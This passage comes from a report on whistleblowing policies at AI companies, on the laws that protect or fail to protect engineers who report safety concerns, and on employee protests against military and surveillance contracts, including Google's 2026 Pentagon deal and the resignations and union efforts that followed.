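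| Meta | Under a planned AI procedure, a governance team, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk | Yes | None published | Government agencies |
| Microsoft | Existing company-wide channels | Yes | Not specified in its AI framework | Not specified in its AI framework |
| OpenAI | Compliance, managers, HR or Legal | Yes | For misconduct, acknowledgement in 2 business days and an update in 30 days | Government agencies, and the press in limited circumstances in the EU |
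| xAI | Managers, HR or the legal department | Yes, with no stated technical safeguards | None | Regulators only |

Meta's planned procedure is weak on independence, because the Chief AI Officer would receive reports about the work he leads. Anthropic's procedure has become more independent. In December 2025, reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer went to the company's president, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Anthropic now promises, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as revised in July 2026, that a board member will be among the recipients. OpenAI told the Institute that staff can report to a board member or committee, but the policy it gives them lists no such recipient. OpenAI's Compliance team decides whether to pass a safety concern on to the board's safety committee.

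All six companies promise not to retaliate, but xAI's policy does not name any specific form of retaliation, according to answers it gave the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI (2026) counts deliberately isolating someone as retaliation. OpenAI may also contact people 30 to 45 days after certain investigations close to ask whether anyone has punished them. This check is useful, but it could miss retaliation that comes months later, such as a bad annual review. The Institute gave none of the companies any points for year-long monitoring of retaliation.

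The Institute rated the quality of each policy out of 10, giving Anthropic 5.7, Google DeepMind 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. These scores are a rough guide at best. OpenAI scored zero on whether investigators and anonymous reporters can exchange messages, although its policy says they can. Google DeepMind scored zero on acknowledging reports within seven days, although it had said in the survey that it does, and its high overall score depends largely on its own description of documents that outsiders can't read. AIWI cites a Dutch evaluation of more than 70 companies' whistleblowing systems that placed Google among the bottom three.

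### What OpenAI changed in 2026

OpenAI's new Raising Concerns Policy separates misconduct, such as fraud or deliberate breaches of AI safety rules, from "AI Safety Concerns", which include any good-faith worry that a product could harm customers or society. AIWI had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on the old version, and in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) it judged that the new one met eight of them at least in part. OpenAI said it had already begun the revision when the recommendations arrived. AIWI welcomed the larger role for Compliance because it had worried that company lawyers who handled reports would put the company's interests first.

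OpenAI sets deadlines only for reports of misconduct. For a safety concern, it promises to tell the employee when the review is over, but sets no date. This review is meant to establish whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and OpenAI states that it is not a formal investigation.

That procedure would work well for the engineer who found the skipped test, if the executives approving the model didn't know about it. It would do little for the engineer worried about demonstrators. OpenAI's channel would accept the report, because "misuse potential" counts as a safety concern, but Compliance could close the case if it found that senior staff had considered and approved the contract. The policy offers no appeal, and it lacks the separate procedure for misconduct by senior leaders that AIWI believes Californian law requires.

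Anthropic's published channel is narrower and covers breaches of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which deals with catastrophic risks such as biological weapons and AI that escapes control. A separate internal policy covers violations of law and company rules. Anthropic also has a forum where employees can suggest safety improvements. An engineer could raise concerns there about surveillance by a customer, but this would not trigger the formal procedure that applies to a skipped safety test.

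Confidentiality agreements also limit what employees can say in public. OpenAI (2026) still forbids current and former staff from revealing trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures, and its policy lists leaks to the media as misconduct. Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. An arbitrator barred former Meta director Sarah Wynn-Williams from promoting her memoir about the company, with a $50,000 penalty for each breach of her exit agreement.

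### Dangers that break no law

A company's promise not to retaliate may not be enforceable. AIWI notes that internal policies generally create no legal rights unless they explicitly grant them, and most American employers can dismiss people without giving a reason. An engineer fired after reporting a concern therefore usually has to rely on a statute.

American whistleblower statutes mostly protect people who report violations of particular laws, such as those against securities fraud or unsafe workplaces. No general law requires a company to show that an AI model is safe before releasing it, so a reckless release may be legal, and an employee who reports it may not be protected. The Right to Warn signatories complained about this gap. An engineer can sometimes report a safety concern as a violation of an existing law. For instance, if a company has told investors that it tests every model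 for dangerous abilities, skipping the test might be fraud. This is rarely possible when the concern is the sale of a lawful product to a lawful government customer.

People who report to the wrong recipient can also lose legal protection. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the US Supreme Court held that the Dodd-Frank Act protects people from retaliation only if they have reported a securities violation to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), not just inside their company. The older Sarbanes-Oxley Act does protect some internal reports of fraud.

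AIWI cites figures which suggest that internal reporting is dangerous. About 75% of people who won SEC whistleblower awards had reported internally first, while people who reported internally accounted for 95% of documented retaliation cases. These figures describe different groups, so they don't establish how much more often people who report internally suffer retaliation than those who don't. If the groups were the same, the ratio would be about six to one ((95 ÷ 75) ÷ (5 ÷ 25) ≈ 6.3), but the true ratio could be much smaller or larger. Some difference is to be expected, because an employer can't punish a tip to a regulator that it never hears about.

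### California, Europe and Congress

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Anthropic endorsed it, although The Information reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections. SB 53 protects certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. It also protects them when they report that a developer has violated the Act. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Illinois's SB 315 has matching provisions.

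If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, SB 53 requires the developer to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This helps because retaliation is hard to prove. But the law covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which could exclude an engineer who came across the skipped test by chance. OpenAI appears to let all staff use its channel for such concerns, which AIWI praised. SB 53 protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and managers, but not to journalists.

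Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The risk must also involve dangers such as a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. Using a model to identify demonstrators does not qualify. California's general whistleblower law would protect an engineer who reported this surveillance with reasonable cause to believe it was illegal. It would not protect one who thought the surveillance was legal but wrong.

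European law is broader in some respects. The EU's 2019 Whistleblowing Directive requires organizations with at least 50 workers to have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. People may also report directly to the authorities. The directive covers breaches of EU rules on privacy, product safety and other subjects, and since 2 August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act. The directive therefore protects an engineer who reports that a face-recognition database breaks data protection rules, even if nobody is in physical danger.

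The directive sometimes also protects people who go to the press. OpenAI explains to its European staff that they may do so if earlier reports brought no appropriate action in time, if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger, or if reporting to the authorities would probably lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence. But the directive still deals with breaches of law, and the AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

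US Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who report violations of federal law involving AI, security lapses that could let someone steal the technology, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The last category would cover many dangers that involve no illegal conduct, and it would not have SB 53's threshold of 50 deaths. People who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and later sue, and employers could not make workers sign away these rights. The bill does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again.

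### Classified work

An engineer who works on a classified military system can report concerns to fewer people. In the United States, giving classified information to someone who isn't authorized to receive it can be a crime, even if the information reveals wrongdoing, so an engineer who goes to a journalist could be imprisoned. The engineer may also be unable to use the AI company's own hotline if the people who run it lack the necessary clearance.

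US federal law protects employees of defence contractors who tell an inspector general, a member of Congress or certain other officials about violations of law connected with a contract, or about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. An engineer who warns that a targeting system will hit the wrong people could argue that this is such a danger, even if no one has broken a law. That argument is less certain to succeed if the people at risk are foreign civilians. Separate, narrower rules cover intelligence agency staff, who usually take concerns to an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees.

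California's SB 53 adds little protection for engineers who report concerns about government uses of AI, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. Engineers on classified projects also need a government security clearance to do their jobs. Federal law forbids agencies to revoke a clearance as punishment for a protected report, but courts are reluctant to question agencies' decisions about who should hold one.

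### Thirty whistleblowers

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines what usually happens to whistleblowers. The researchers randomly selected 30 people from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. The researchers spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, reading interviews and news coverage.

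Half of the whistleblowers first reported to someone inside the organization, but at least 83% had gone outside it by their last report. At least two-thirds first reported within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. In at least 87% of cases they seemed to act partly for moral reasons, but about a third also had a grudge.

Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43% to 57% of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied. The figure is a range because some outcomes are unknown. Thirteen people's careers certainly suffered, and four more may have. Another 17% to 30% benefited. Retaliation affected 57% to 67%, and at least four people received death threats.

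Four of the 30 whistleblowers (13%) sought anonymity. Authorities later identified two of them, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, who had leaked classified documents and went to prison. The researchers warn that 13% is probably far too low for whistleblowers in general, because anonymous sources are less likely to become famous. They recommend that a government whistleblower office for AI accept anonymous tips, pay rewards, and advise people who are unsure whether they have seen a violation.

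### Named and anonymous cases from AI companies

AIWI's collection is closer to the subject but even more selective. AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases and published 22. Six have named whistleblowers, and the rest are the 16 anonymous disclosures to journalists, which date from March 2025 to February 2026. Several of the named cases come from the wider technology industry. For example, Frances Haugen disclosed documents about harm caused by Facebook, and Lukasz Krupski reported safety problems at Tesla.

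Jack Poulson's case is the closest to a dispute over downstream use. He spent about a month asking within Google for an explanation of Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, before he resigned and campaigned against it. Google ended the project. Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, warned that the company's image generator produced violent and sexual pictures, and took the matter to the Federal Trade Commission and the Senate. Microsoft kept the product on sale but strengthened its safeguards.

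AIWI found that the company changed something in all six named cases. The whistleblower may not have caused the change in every case, since many other Google employees also protested against Dragonfly. Three of the six whistleblowers founded organizations that work on AI accountability, and one still works for the company they criticized. Krupski won two legal cases and about £10,000 but remains unemployed.

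Six of the 16 anonymous cases concern OpenAI and five concern xAI. In one of the OpenAI cases, insiders said the company had cut the time for testing its main models from months to days, and sometimes tested earlier versions than the ones it released. In another, OpenAI's security team reportedly used a special version of ChatGPT, with access to internal messages and documents, to work out which employees could have leaked material to the press. Anonymity protects employees less when their employer can run searches like this.

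### Why successful reports stay invisible

Both collections leave out most of the reports that led an employer to fix the problem, which makes internal reporting look hopeless. Suppose one company receives 100 reports and acts on 90, while another receives 20 and acts on 10. Each ignores ten people. If one in ten of those people goes to a newspaper, each company produces one public case in which internal reporting failed. A researcher who collects only public cases cannot tell that one company acts on 90% of reports and the other on 50%.

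Beri and Baker found that half of first reports were internal. The share is probably higher among whistleblowers in general, because their sample of famous cases leaves out people whose managers listened and who therefore had no reason to become famous. It also leaves out people whose warnings never had any effect. Studying more famous cases would not correct either omission.

Researchers need to know how many people used a reporting channel and what happened to each report. AIWI has pressed companies to publish these figures. OpenAI had not committed to doing so, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* (2025). The Future of Life Institute names Microsoft among large companies that publish annual statistics. Anthropic promises its board quarterly updates on reports of possible breaches of its scaling policy, including reports it could not substantiate, but has not promised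 to publish the updates.

Evidence from other industries suggests that internal reporting channels can work. AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American public companies. It found that companies with more reports faced fewer and smaller government fines and fewer serious lawsuits. The channels did not necessarily cause the difference, because well-run companies may both attract more reports and break fewer laws. Fewer fines also would not show that a channel helps engineers who object to a lawful customer, since a company can ignore their objections without being fined.

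## Employee protest over military and surveillance contracts

Reporting channels and whistleblower laws give little help to an engineer who objects to a lawful customer, because the managers who would read the report have usually already approved the contract. The engineer can still look for colleagues who share the objection. Since 2018, employees at Google, Microsoft, Palantir and other companies have protested together against military and surveillance contracts, and in a few cases their employer has backed down.

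### From private worry to shared responsibility

People who worry about how others use their work often think few of their peers do. The students in Abdalla and colleagues' survey, for instance, underestimated how many people in their field shared their concern about military use. A petition corrects that mistake if people can see how many others have signed.

Protesting together can also change what employees consider their responsibility. In April 2026, hundreds of Google employees wrote to their chief executive that "our proximity to this technology creates a responsibility" to prevent its worst uses, as quoted by People Matters. They also called it "technology we're playing a key role in building", as quoted by HR Grapevine (2026). Most of the engineers whom Widder and Nafus interviewed individually had assigned that responsibility to someone else. An engineer who writes as part of a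 group can accept some responsibility for a general-purpose model without claiming to control it alone.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter explained in 1978 why some protests grow quickly while others hardly begin. In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must join before that person will. Suppose 100 employees are considering a petition, and their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The first signs unprompted, the second follows, and eventually all 100 have signed. If the second person's threshold is 2 instead of 1, the petition stops at one signature, even though the other 99 thresholds have not changed. In general, if *F*(*x*) is the share of staff who would sign once a share *x* has signed, the petition stops growing at the lowest *x* where *F*(*x*) = *x*.

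A short list of signatures is weak evidence that few employees care, because managers can keep the list short by making it harder to find out who else has signed.

Signing a petition can also end a person's involvement, because someone who has joined 600 others may feel that they have done their part. A company that ignores the petition loses nothing unless some signatories then withhold their work.

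### Maven and Dragonfly

The 2018 protest against Project Maven, Google's drone-footage work for the Pentagon, became the model for later ones. Employees demanded that Google cancel the work and promise never to build "warfare technology". The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* puts the final signature count at roughly 4,000, and TechSpot puts it above 4,600. About a dozen people resigned. According to press reports at the time, nine other engineers in the cloud business refused to build a security feature that Google needed to win classified contracts.

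Few employees had known about Maven until colleagues began discussing it internally. Diane Greene, who ran Google Cloud, and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, had to decide whether to keep the contract. In June 2018 Greene told staff that Google would not renew it, which met the protesters' first demand. Google then partly met their second by publishing AI principles that ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violated international norms, but allowed other military work. The Pentagon continued the programme because Palantir took over the work.

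Only a few hundred of Google's roughly 88,000 employees knew of Dragonfly, the Chinese search engine over which Jack Poulson resigned, when The Intercept revealed it in August 2018. Employees who had felt no responsibility for the project because they had never heard of it began organizing against it that month. About 1,400 signed a letter demanding more openness and a role for staff in ethical reviews, complaining that they lacked the information to make "ethically-informed decisions about our work". Members of Congress and human rights groups also criticized the project, and in July 2019 a Google executive told a Senate committee that the company had ended it.

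### Google withdraws its pledge

On 4 February 2025, Google removed the ban on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement, which cited global competition for leadership in AI. According to The Irish Times' *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use* (2026), he said the world had changed since Google bought DeepMind in 2014. He added that several companies now had frontier models and that American technology companies had a duty to help the country defend itself.

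Some employees criticized the change on internal message boards. That spring, newspapers reported that about 300 DeepMind staff in London wanted to join the Communication Workers Union. They wanted the pledge back, but Google did not restore it.

Employees responded much less strongly than in 2018, although the change affected far more than one contract. A revised principle gives employees little to refuse because it doesn't immediately change anyone's work, and it identifies no customer or victim. By the time a particular contract appeared, the written promise that protesters could have quoted against it was gone.

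### Microsoft and Palantir

Microsoft employees in a group called No Azure for Apartheid demanded that the company stop selling cloud services and AI to the Israeli military. In April 2025 two engineers interrupted the company's fiftieth-anniversary celebrations, and both lost their jobs. In August The Guardian and two Israeli publications reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Protesters camped at Microsoft's headquarters, where police arrested 18 people in one day. Others occupied the office of the company's president, Brad Smith. Microsoft fired four employees over the August protests.

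In September Microsoft cut off some of that unit's cloud and AI services, though it kept its other Israeli military contracts. Smith credited the newspaper's reporting and said Microsoft's privacy commitments stopped it from looking at what customers stored. The people who could end the service therefore learned from journalists how the unit was using it. Two years of protest had made the decision more likely, but it followed a documented breach of Microsoft's terms of service. The unit reportedly planned to move its data to Amazon.

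Palantir's business depends on government customers, so its managers had more to lose by giving in to protests. In 2019 more than 200 employees signed a letter to Alexander Karp, the chief executive, about the company's software for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement. A smaller group asked Palantir to give the profits from that work to charity. Karp renewed the contract that August. In May 2025, 13 former employees published a letter accusing Palantir's leaders of abandoning the company's founding principles. They could speak more freely than current staff but could no longer put pressure on the company by refusing to work.

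### The Pentagon's demand in 2026

In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others. Early in 2026 it pressed the companies to make their models available on classified networks for any lawful use, without their standard restrictions, according to Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026). Anthropic wanted to keep two restrictions, one on mass surveillance of Americans and one on lethal autonomous weapons. In late February the Pentagon gave the company until the 27th to drop them, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. President Trump then ordered government agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI announced its own deal the same day.

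This ultimatum was public, so Google's staff had an unusually long warning. They also knew roughly where their leaders stood. TechSpot reports that at a DeepMind meeting in January, the executive Tom Lue said the company was "leaning more" into national security work, and Hassabis said he was comfortable with its position. Pichai could sign or refuse, and Hassabis and Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, could try to influence him, but the employees who felt most responsible had no formal say.

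### A petition to one executive

Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, began by opposing Google's sales of cloud services to the Department of Homeland Security after the department's officers killed two people in January. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, he describes how this opposition grew into a campaign against a military deal without limits. He thought Google would barely notice if 100 ordinary research engineers left, but could not do without a few people who were very hard to replace.

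He chose Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of its Gemini team. Dean had signed a pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 he posted that mass surveillance violated the US Constitution. Dean evidently felt some responsibility, and his departure would have hurt the company, but the decision was still Pichai's.

On 26 February Turner posted an appeal in a DeepMind discussion channel, and more than 125 colleagues responded with a heart. He understood that Google discouraged organizing in large channels, so he contacted them privately and asked them to sign a petition to Dean. He says about 250 people in Google's AI and research divisions signed within a day or two. Firstpost, citing The New York Times, reports more than 100, which may be an earlier count. The signatories asked Dean to "do everything in your power to stop any deal" that crossed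 their red lines on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

The hearts worked much as Granovetter's model would suggest, because each one showed the other employees that they were not alone. But the petition also shifted responsibility to Dean. That was sensible, since Dean had more power than all 250 signatories, but risky, because the outcome then depended on one person's decision.

In March 2026, Dean and other researchers from Google and OpenAI signed a court brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. Dean's signature is on the public record, but Turner is the only source for his claim that he recruited Dean and eight of the 18 DeepMind signatories. The New York Times reported that month that the brief had added to Pentagon officials' fears that Google might withdraw from military work again, as it had with Maven after employees protested in 2018.

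### Turner's contract proposal

Turner met Dean for lunch on 17 March and brought a 25-page proposal. It ruled out autonomous targeting without human control and profiling people who were not under suspicion, but allowed military uses such as missile defence. The chief scientist would appoint a seven-member review body to advise on contracts. Google Cloud would have two seats, and no review could delay a contract by more than ten days. Pichai could overrule the body, but Google would have to tell all its AI staff in a yearly report when he did.

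The design would have connected parts of the review process that Google's structure kept separate. Reviewers would have known what a contract allowed, one named person would have been responsible for the reviews, and employees would have learned when executives ignored the reviews. Its weakness was that it gave the reviewers no veto. Turner admits that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms, in which case he wanted Google to walk away from the deal.

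Turner's is the only account of what happened to the proposal inside Google. He says that Dean did not take up the idea of leading the review body, and that several senior employees had signalled they would take a stand if Dean did. If so, they were all waiting for Dean to act, and when he did not, neither did they. Turner then wrote directly to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff assess the document. Junior colleagues reviewed it favourably, but the senior staff never gave him a verdict.

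Turner also guesses that Dean never threatened to resign, because otherwise the final contract would have contained some binding limits. That inference is weak, since Dean could have made the threat and failed, or argued in private for something Pichai rejected. Neither Dean nor Hassabis has given a comparable account of these weeks.

Turner says senior managers kept assuring him that Google would not give in. Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* says an unnamed DeepMind researcher described the same assurances. This partly supports Turner's account, unless he was that researcher. If managers did say this, colleagues who trusted them had a reason to put off protesting.

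### The contract and the letter

On Monday 27 April, employees sent Pichai an open letter urging him to refuse all classified work. According to Quartz (2026), the employees also wanted Google to disclose its existing defence contracts and set up a permanent ethics board that included employees. The Irish Times reported more than 560 signatures, while AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) gives more than 600, including over 20 directors and vice presidents. About two-fifths of the signatories worked in the AI division and a similar share in the cloud business. A third of the signatories withheld their names.

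The signatories argued that only a complete refusal would work. Under a classified contract, they wrote, harmful uses "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them". They were right to act before the contract was signed, since they could have found out little afterwards. Turner signed the letter but thought classification was the wrong place to draw the line, since some classified work is harmless or useful.

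Google signed the contract at four o'clock that afternoon, according to a source in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Turner learned of it shortly before midnight from a group chat. As Reuters describes the reported terms:

- The Pentagon may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose".
- The parties agree that the models "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.
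- Google has no right to veto lawful government decisions about operations.
- Google must help to adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

The second term is weaker than it looks. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, said that OpenAI's contract seemed to contain some guarantee against certain kinds of domestic surveillance and that Google's did not (Beatrice Nolan, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, 2026). However, he was comparing incomplete texts, because OpenAI had published only part of its agreement. Google also cannot monitor what the models do on classified networks, because those networks are cut off from the public internet.

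Signing the contract further separated responsibility for the models from knowledge of their use. Military users would know what the models did, executives had given up the power to forbid a lawful use, and the engineers who had improved Gemini would not know what it was used for. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that "the things I’ve pushed to improve" might now help to harm people without enough oversight. Andreas Kirsch, another DeepMind researcher, said he was "incredibly ashamed", according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*.

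By early May the letter had around 1,000 signatures, according to the researcher who spoke to Nolan. Google's parent company has more than doubled in size since 2018, so that is well under 1% of its staff, compared with around 5% for Maven. Some of the difference arose because employees could see little of the contract or the protest. The researcher said that Google had never clearly told staff about the contract, and that many did not know about the letter either. Laura Nolan, a former Google engineer who resigned over Maven, said the company had learned from that protest and closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. In Granovetter's terms, employees with low thresholds for joining could no longer tell that others had joined.

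### Google's reasons and the staff who accept defence work

The day after the signing, Kent Walker, the president of global affairs at Google's parent company, told staff that Google had "proudly" worked with defence departments since its early days. The Financial Times' *Google told staff it is ‘proud’ of Pentagon AI contract* reports that he said working with governments would help democracies benefit from responsible technology. He wrote that Google's earlier classified projects had included cyber security, translation for diplomats and healthcare for veterans, and added that governments could already run open-source AI on their own systems. Walker agreed that AI was not suitable for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. A spokesperson told Reuters that giving the Pentagon access to commercial models on standard industry terms was "a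 responsible approach to supporting national security".

Walker's point about open-source AI is a version of the argument that someone else would do it anyway. It would be stronger if free models were as useful to the Pentagon as Gemini, but then the Pentagon would have little reason to pay for Gemini. His appeal to democracy is stronger, as it was when Karp made it, but it depends on laws that lag behind the technology. Legal experts told Beatrice Nolan that American agencies can lawfully buy personal data from brokers and analyse it with AI, which in practice amounts to mass surveillance.

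Google did refuse one military project that year, withdrawing on 11 February from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice control for swarms of autonomous drones. It told the government that it lacked resources, but The Next Web reported that records seen by Bloomberg showed the decision followed an internal ethics review. Google seems to accept responsibility for building a weapon but to leave the customer responsible for what a general model does. An executive whom Bowne interviewed made much the same distinction.

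Employees who support the Pentagon contract have said much less in public than those who oppose it, and most of the open defence has come from executives. One organizer of the April letter told the Financial Times that there was "almost total consensus against the programme in DeepMind". The signatures are not enough to confirm this, since two-fifths of the 560 is about 225 people in a division that employs thousands. Aiken and colleagues surveyed AI professionals in 2020 and found that more felt positive than negative about Pentagon-funded work. Some of the DeepMind employees who didn't sign probably agree with Hassabis, while others disagree but are afraid or busy.

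### Resignations and a union

Turner left DeepMind on 9 June without another job. René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for Android phone security, resigned the same month and told colleagues that management had "lost its moral compass". He called his decision "unavoidable" (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*).

Dean left in August, but the Pentagon deal may have had nothing to do with it. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* reports that he was starting a company with several colleagues, that Google would invest in it, and that he wanted more freedom to pursue scientific discoveries. Google lost the person Turner had thought it could not do without, and it kept the contract. The same article cites company sources who blamed low morale for part of a months-long delay to a Gemini model. They did not tie the low morale to military work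 in particular, but if the contract contributed to it, the contract also helped delay the model, a harm to Google that would not appear in any petition.

Kirsch resigned in early October, and Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned later that month. Liguori had joined in 2023 to work on routing electricity more efficiently. According to Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, she began to doubt her role as she learned about Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with Israel. The day after Google announced the Pentagon deal, she stopped working, using a combination of sick leave and holiday. In her farewell letter she urged colleagues to "stay human" and wrote that she no longer expected the technology to benefit society overall. Her electricity research had not become more military, but she had come to hold herself responsible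 for the company as well as for her own project, much as Kutz would.

*我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese article, reports on BBC interviews with Kirsch and Liguori. Kirsch thought Google could not veto how the Pentagon used its AI and appeared to know little about that use. Liguori said people at Google feared retaliation and felt watched, and that she was in principle never allowed to criticize the company. Google replied that it has safe channels for raising concerns and strict rules against retaliation.

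Others stayed and organized. In May, DeepMind staff in London asked Google to recognize two unions, the CWU and Unite. They wanted Google to end American and Israeli military use of its AI, restore the old pledge, create an independent ethics body, and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). The CWU said that 98% of its voting members at DeepMind backed the bid, but staff outside the union had no vote. It also spoke of "research strikes", in which employees would stop working on products such as Gemini.

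After talks failed, the unions applied on 12 November to the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that can order a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). A union official said Google had treated the unions' request as a box-ticking exercise. Google said it had acted in good faith and listened to employees for and against a union. Steinhorn reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) that by 1 December employees expected to vote soon, and that the union would represent 1,200 people.

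A union could speak for employees who are afraid to speak for themselves. It would also make individuals less alone in refusing, as Davis thought a professional code could. But when British law compels an employer to recognize a union, it generally requires bargaining only over pay, hours and holidays, so Google could lose the ballot and still decline to discuss the Pentagon. The right to refuse projects might be the most achievable demand because it concerns working conditions, though a company as large as Google could usually find someone else to do the work.

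### Anthropic and OpenAI

At Anthropic, the people who set the limits also had the power to enforce them. Amodei knew what the Pentagon wanted, could reject it, and took public responsibility for rejecting it. Employees who agreed with him therefore had no need to organize against their own management. His limits were narrower than those of many Google protesters. Anthropic's model was already helping the American military sort data and identify possible targets, as HR Grapevine notes, and Amodei did not object to that.

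Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) treats the dispute over Anthropic's refusal as evidence of how far the administration would go to make technology companies comply. On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the supply-chain designation that followed the refusal, and Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, although a California court had found in August that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

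Limits that depend on executives last only as long as the executives want them. Google's leaders wrote limits in 2018 and deleted them in 2025. Anthropic has kept its limits through a severe test, but if a later chief executive dropped them, its employees would be in the same position as Google's.

OpenAI's management conceded more to protesters than Google's did. OpenAI's February deal with the Pentagon led to dissent among researchers, a boycott of ChatGPT by some customers, and at least one senior resignation. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologized for a deal he called "opportunistic and sloppy" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it, but OpenAI kept supplying the Pentagon. Customers can switch from ChatGPT to a rival chatbot in minutes, which probably strengthened the employees' case.

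### When protest changes a decision

| Protest | What staff could withhold | Publicity | Ease of replacing protesters | Other suppliers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven, 2018 | Skilled work, including a security feature needed for classified contracts | Heavy | Low | Palantir took over | Google let the contract end |
| Dragonfly, 2018 | Work on the project itself | Heavy, with pressure from Congress | Low | Chinese search engines already censored results | Google ended the project |
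| Palantir, 2019 | Work on its main business | Moderate | Unclear | Other data-analysis firms | Palantir renewed the contract |
| Google's pledge, 2025 | No particular project | Brief | Higher after layoffs | Rivals already sold to the military | Google did not restore the pledge |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Little, since few protesters ran the service | Heavy, with leaked evidence | High | Reportedly Amazon | Microsoft cut off some services and dismissed protesters |
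| Google and the Pentagon, 2026 | The work of a few star researchers | Heavy outside Google, limited inside | High for most, low for a few | At least seven | Google signed |

Publicity seems to help most when it reveals something executives cannot defend. Microsoft acted after reporters documented one unit's use of its cloud, whereas months of disruption had mostly led to protesters losing their jobs. Google's critics in 2026 had no such evidence, because nobody had yet used the models under the new contract and outsiders would not see any future use. Secrecy therefore limits what engineers know and also weakens later protests.

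Employees' bargaining power has fallen since 2018. Laura Nolan blamed layoffs and cost-cutting, and said companies hoped AI might replace engineers. A few leading researchers are still extremely hard to replace, as Turner realized, but they are also the employees a company can best afford to keep happy. He worried that Pichai could break up a group of them by offering some a large retention bonus. A researcher acting alone has no group to break up, but can still decide not to threaten to leave.

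The availability of other suppliers is a poor predictor of whether an employer will back down. Google gave up Maven in 2018 even though Palantir was available. Other suppliers can limit what a protest achieves, however, since the Pentagon, and perhaps the Israeli unit, could continue the work with them. The Pentagon had many alternatives in 2026. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that on 1 May the Pentagon named eight companies, including Google, in agreements for classified networks. Executives could tell staff that refusing would achieve nothing, and they had seen from Anthropic's treatment that it might seriously harm the company.

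A DeepMind researcher told Beatrice Nolan that employees' leverage had always come from making controversial projects more trouble than they were worth. That fits these cases better than any one of the four factors. Maven was worth only a few million dollars, so the anger of a few thousand engineers could easily outweigh it. By 2026, Google had to weigh the anger of perhaps a thousand employees against a growing military business and a government that had just punished a competitor for refusing.

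### What a handful of cases cannot prove

Like the collections of whistleblower cases, this set of famous disputes leaves out protests that managers ended with a quiet meeting and those that stopped after a few signatures. The disputes over Maven and the April letter are also not independent trials of the same method. Google's managers learned from Maven how to contain a protest, and the organizers of the April letter told the Financial Times that Maven had inspired them.

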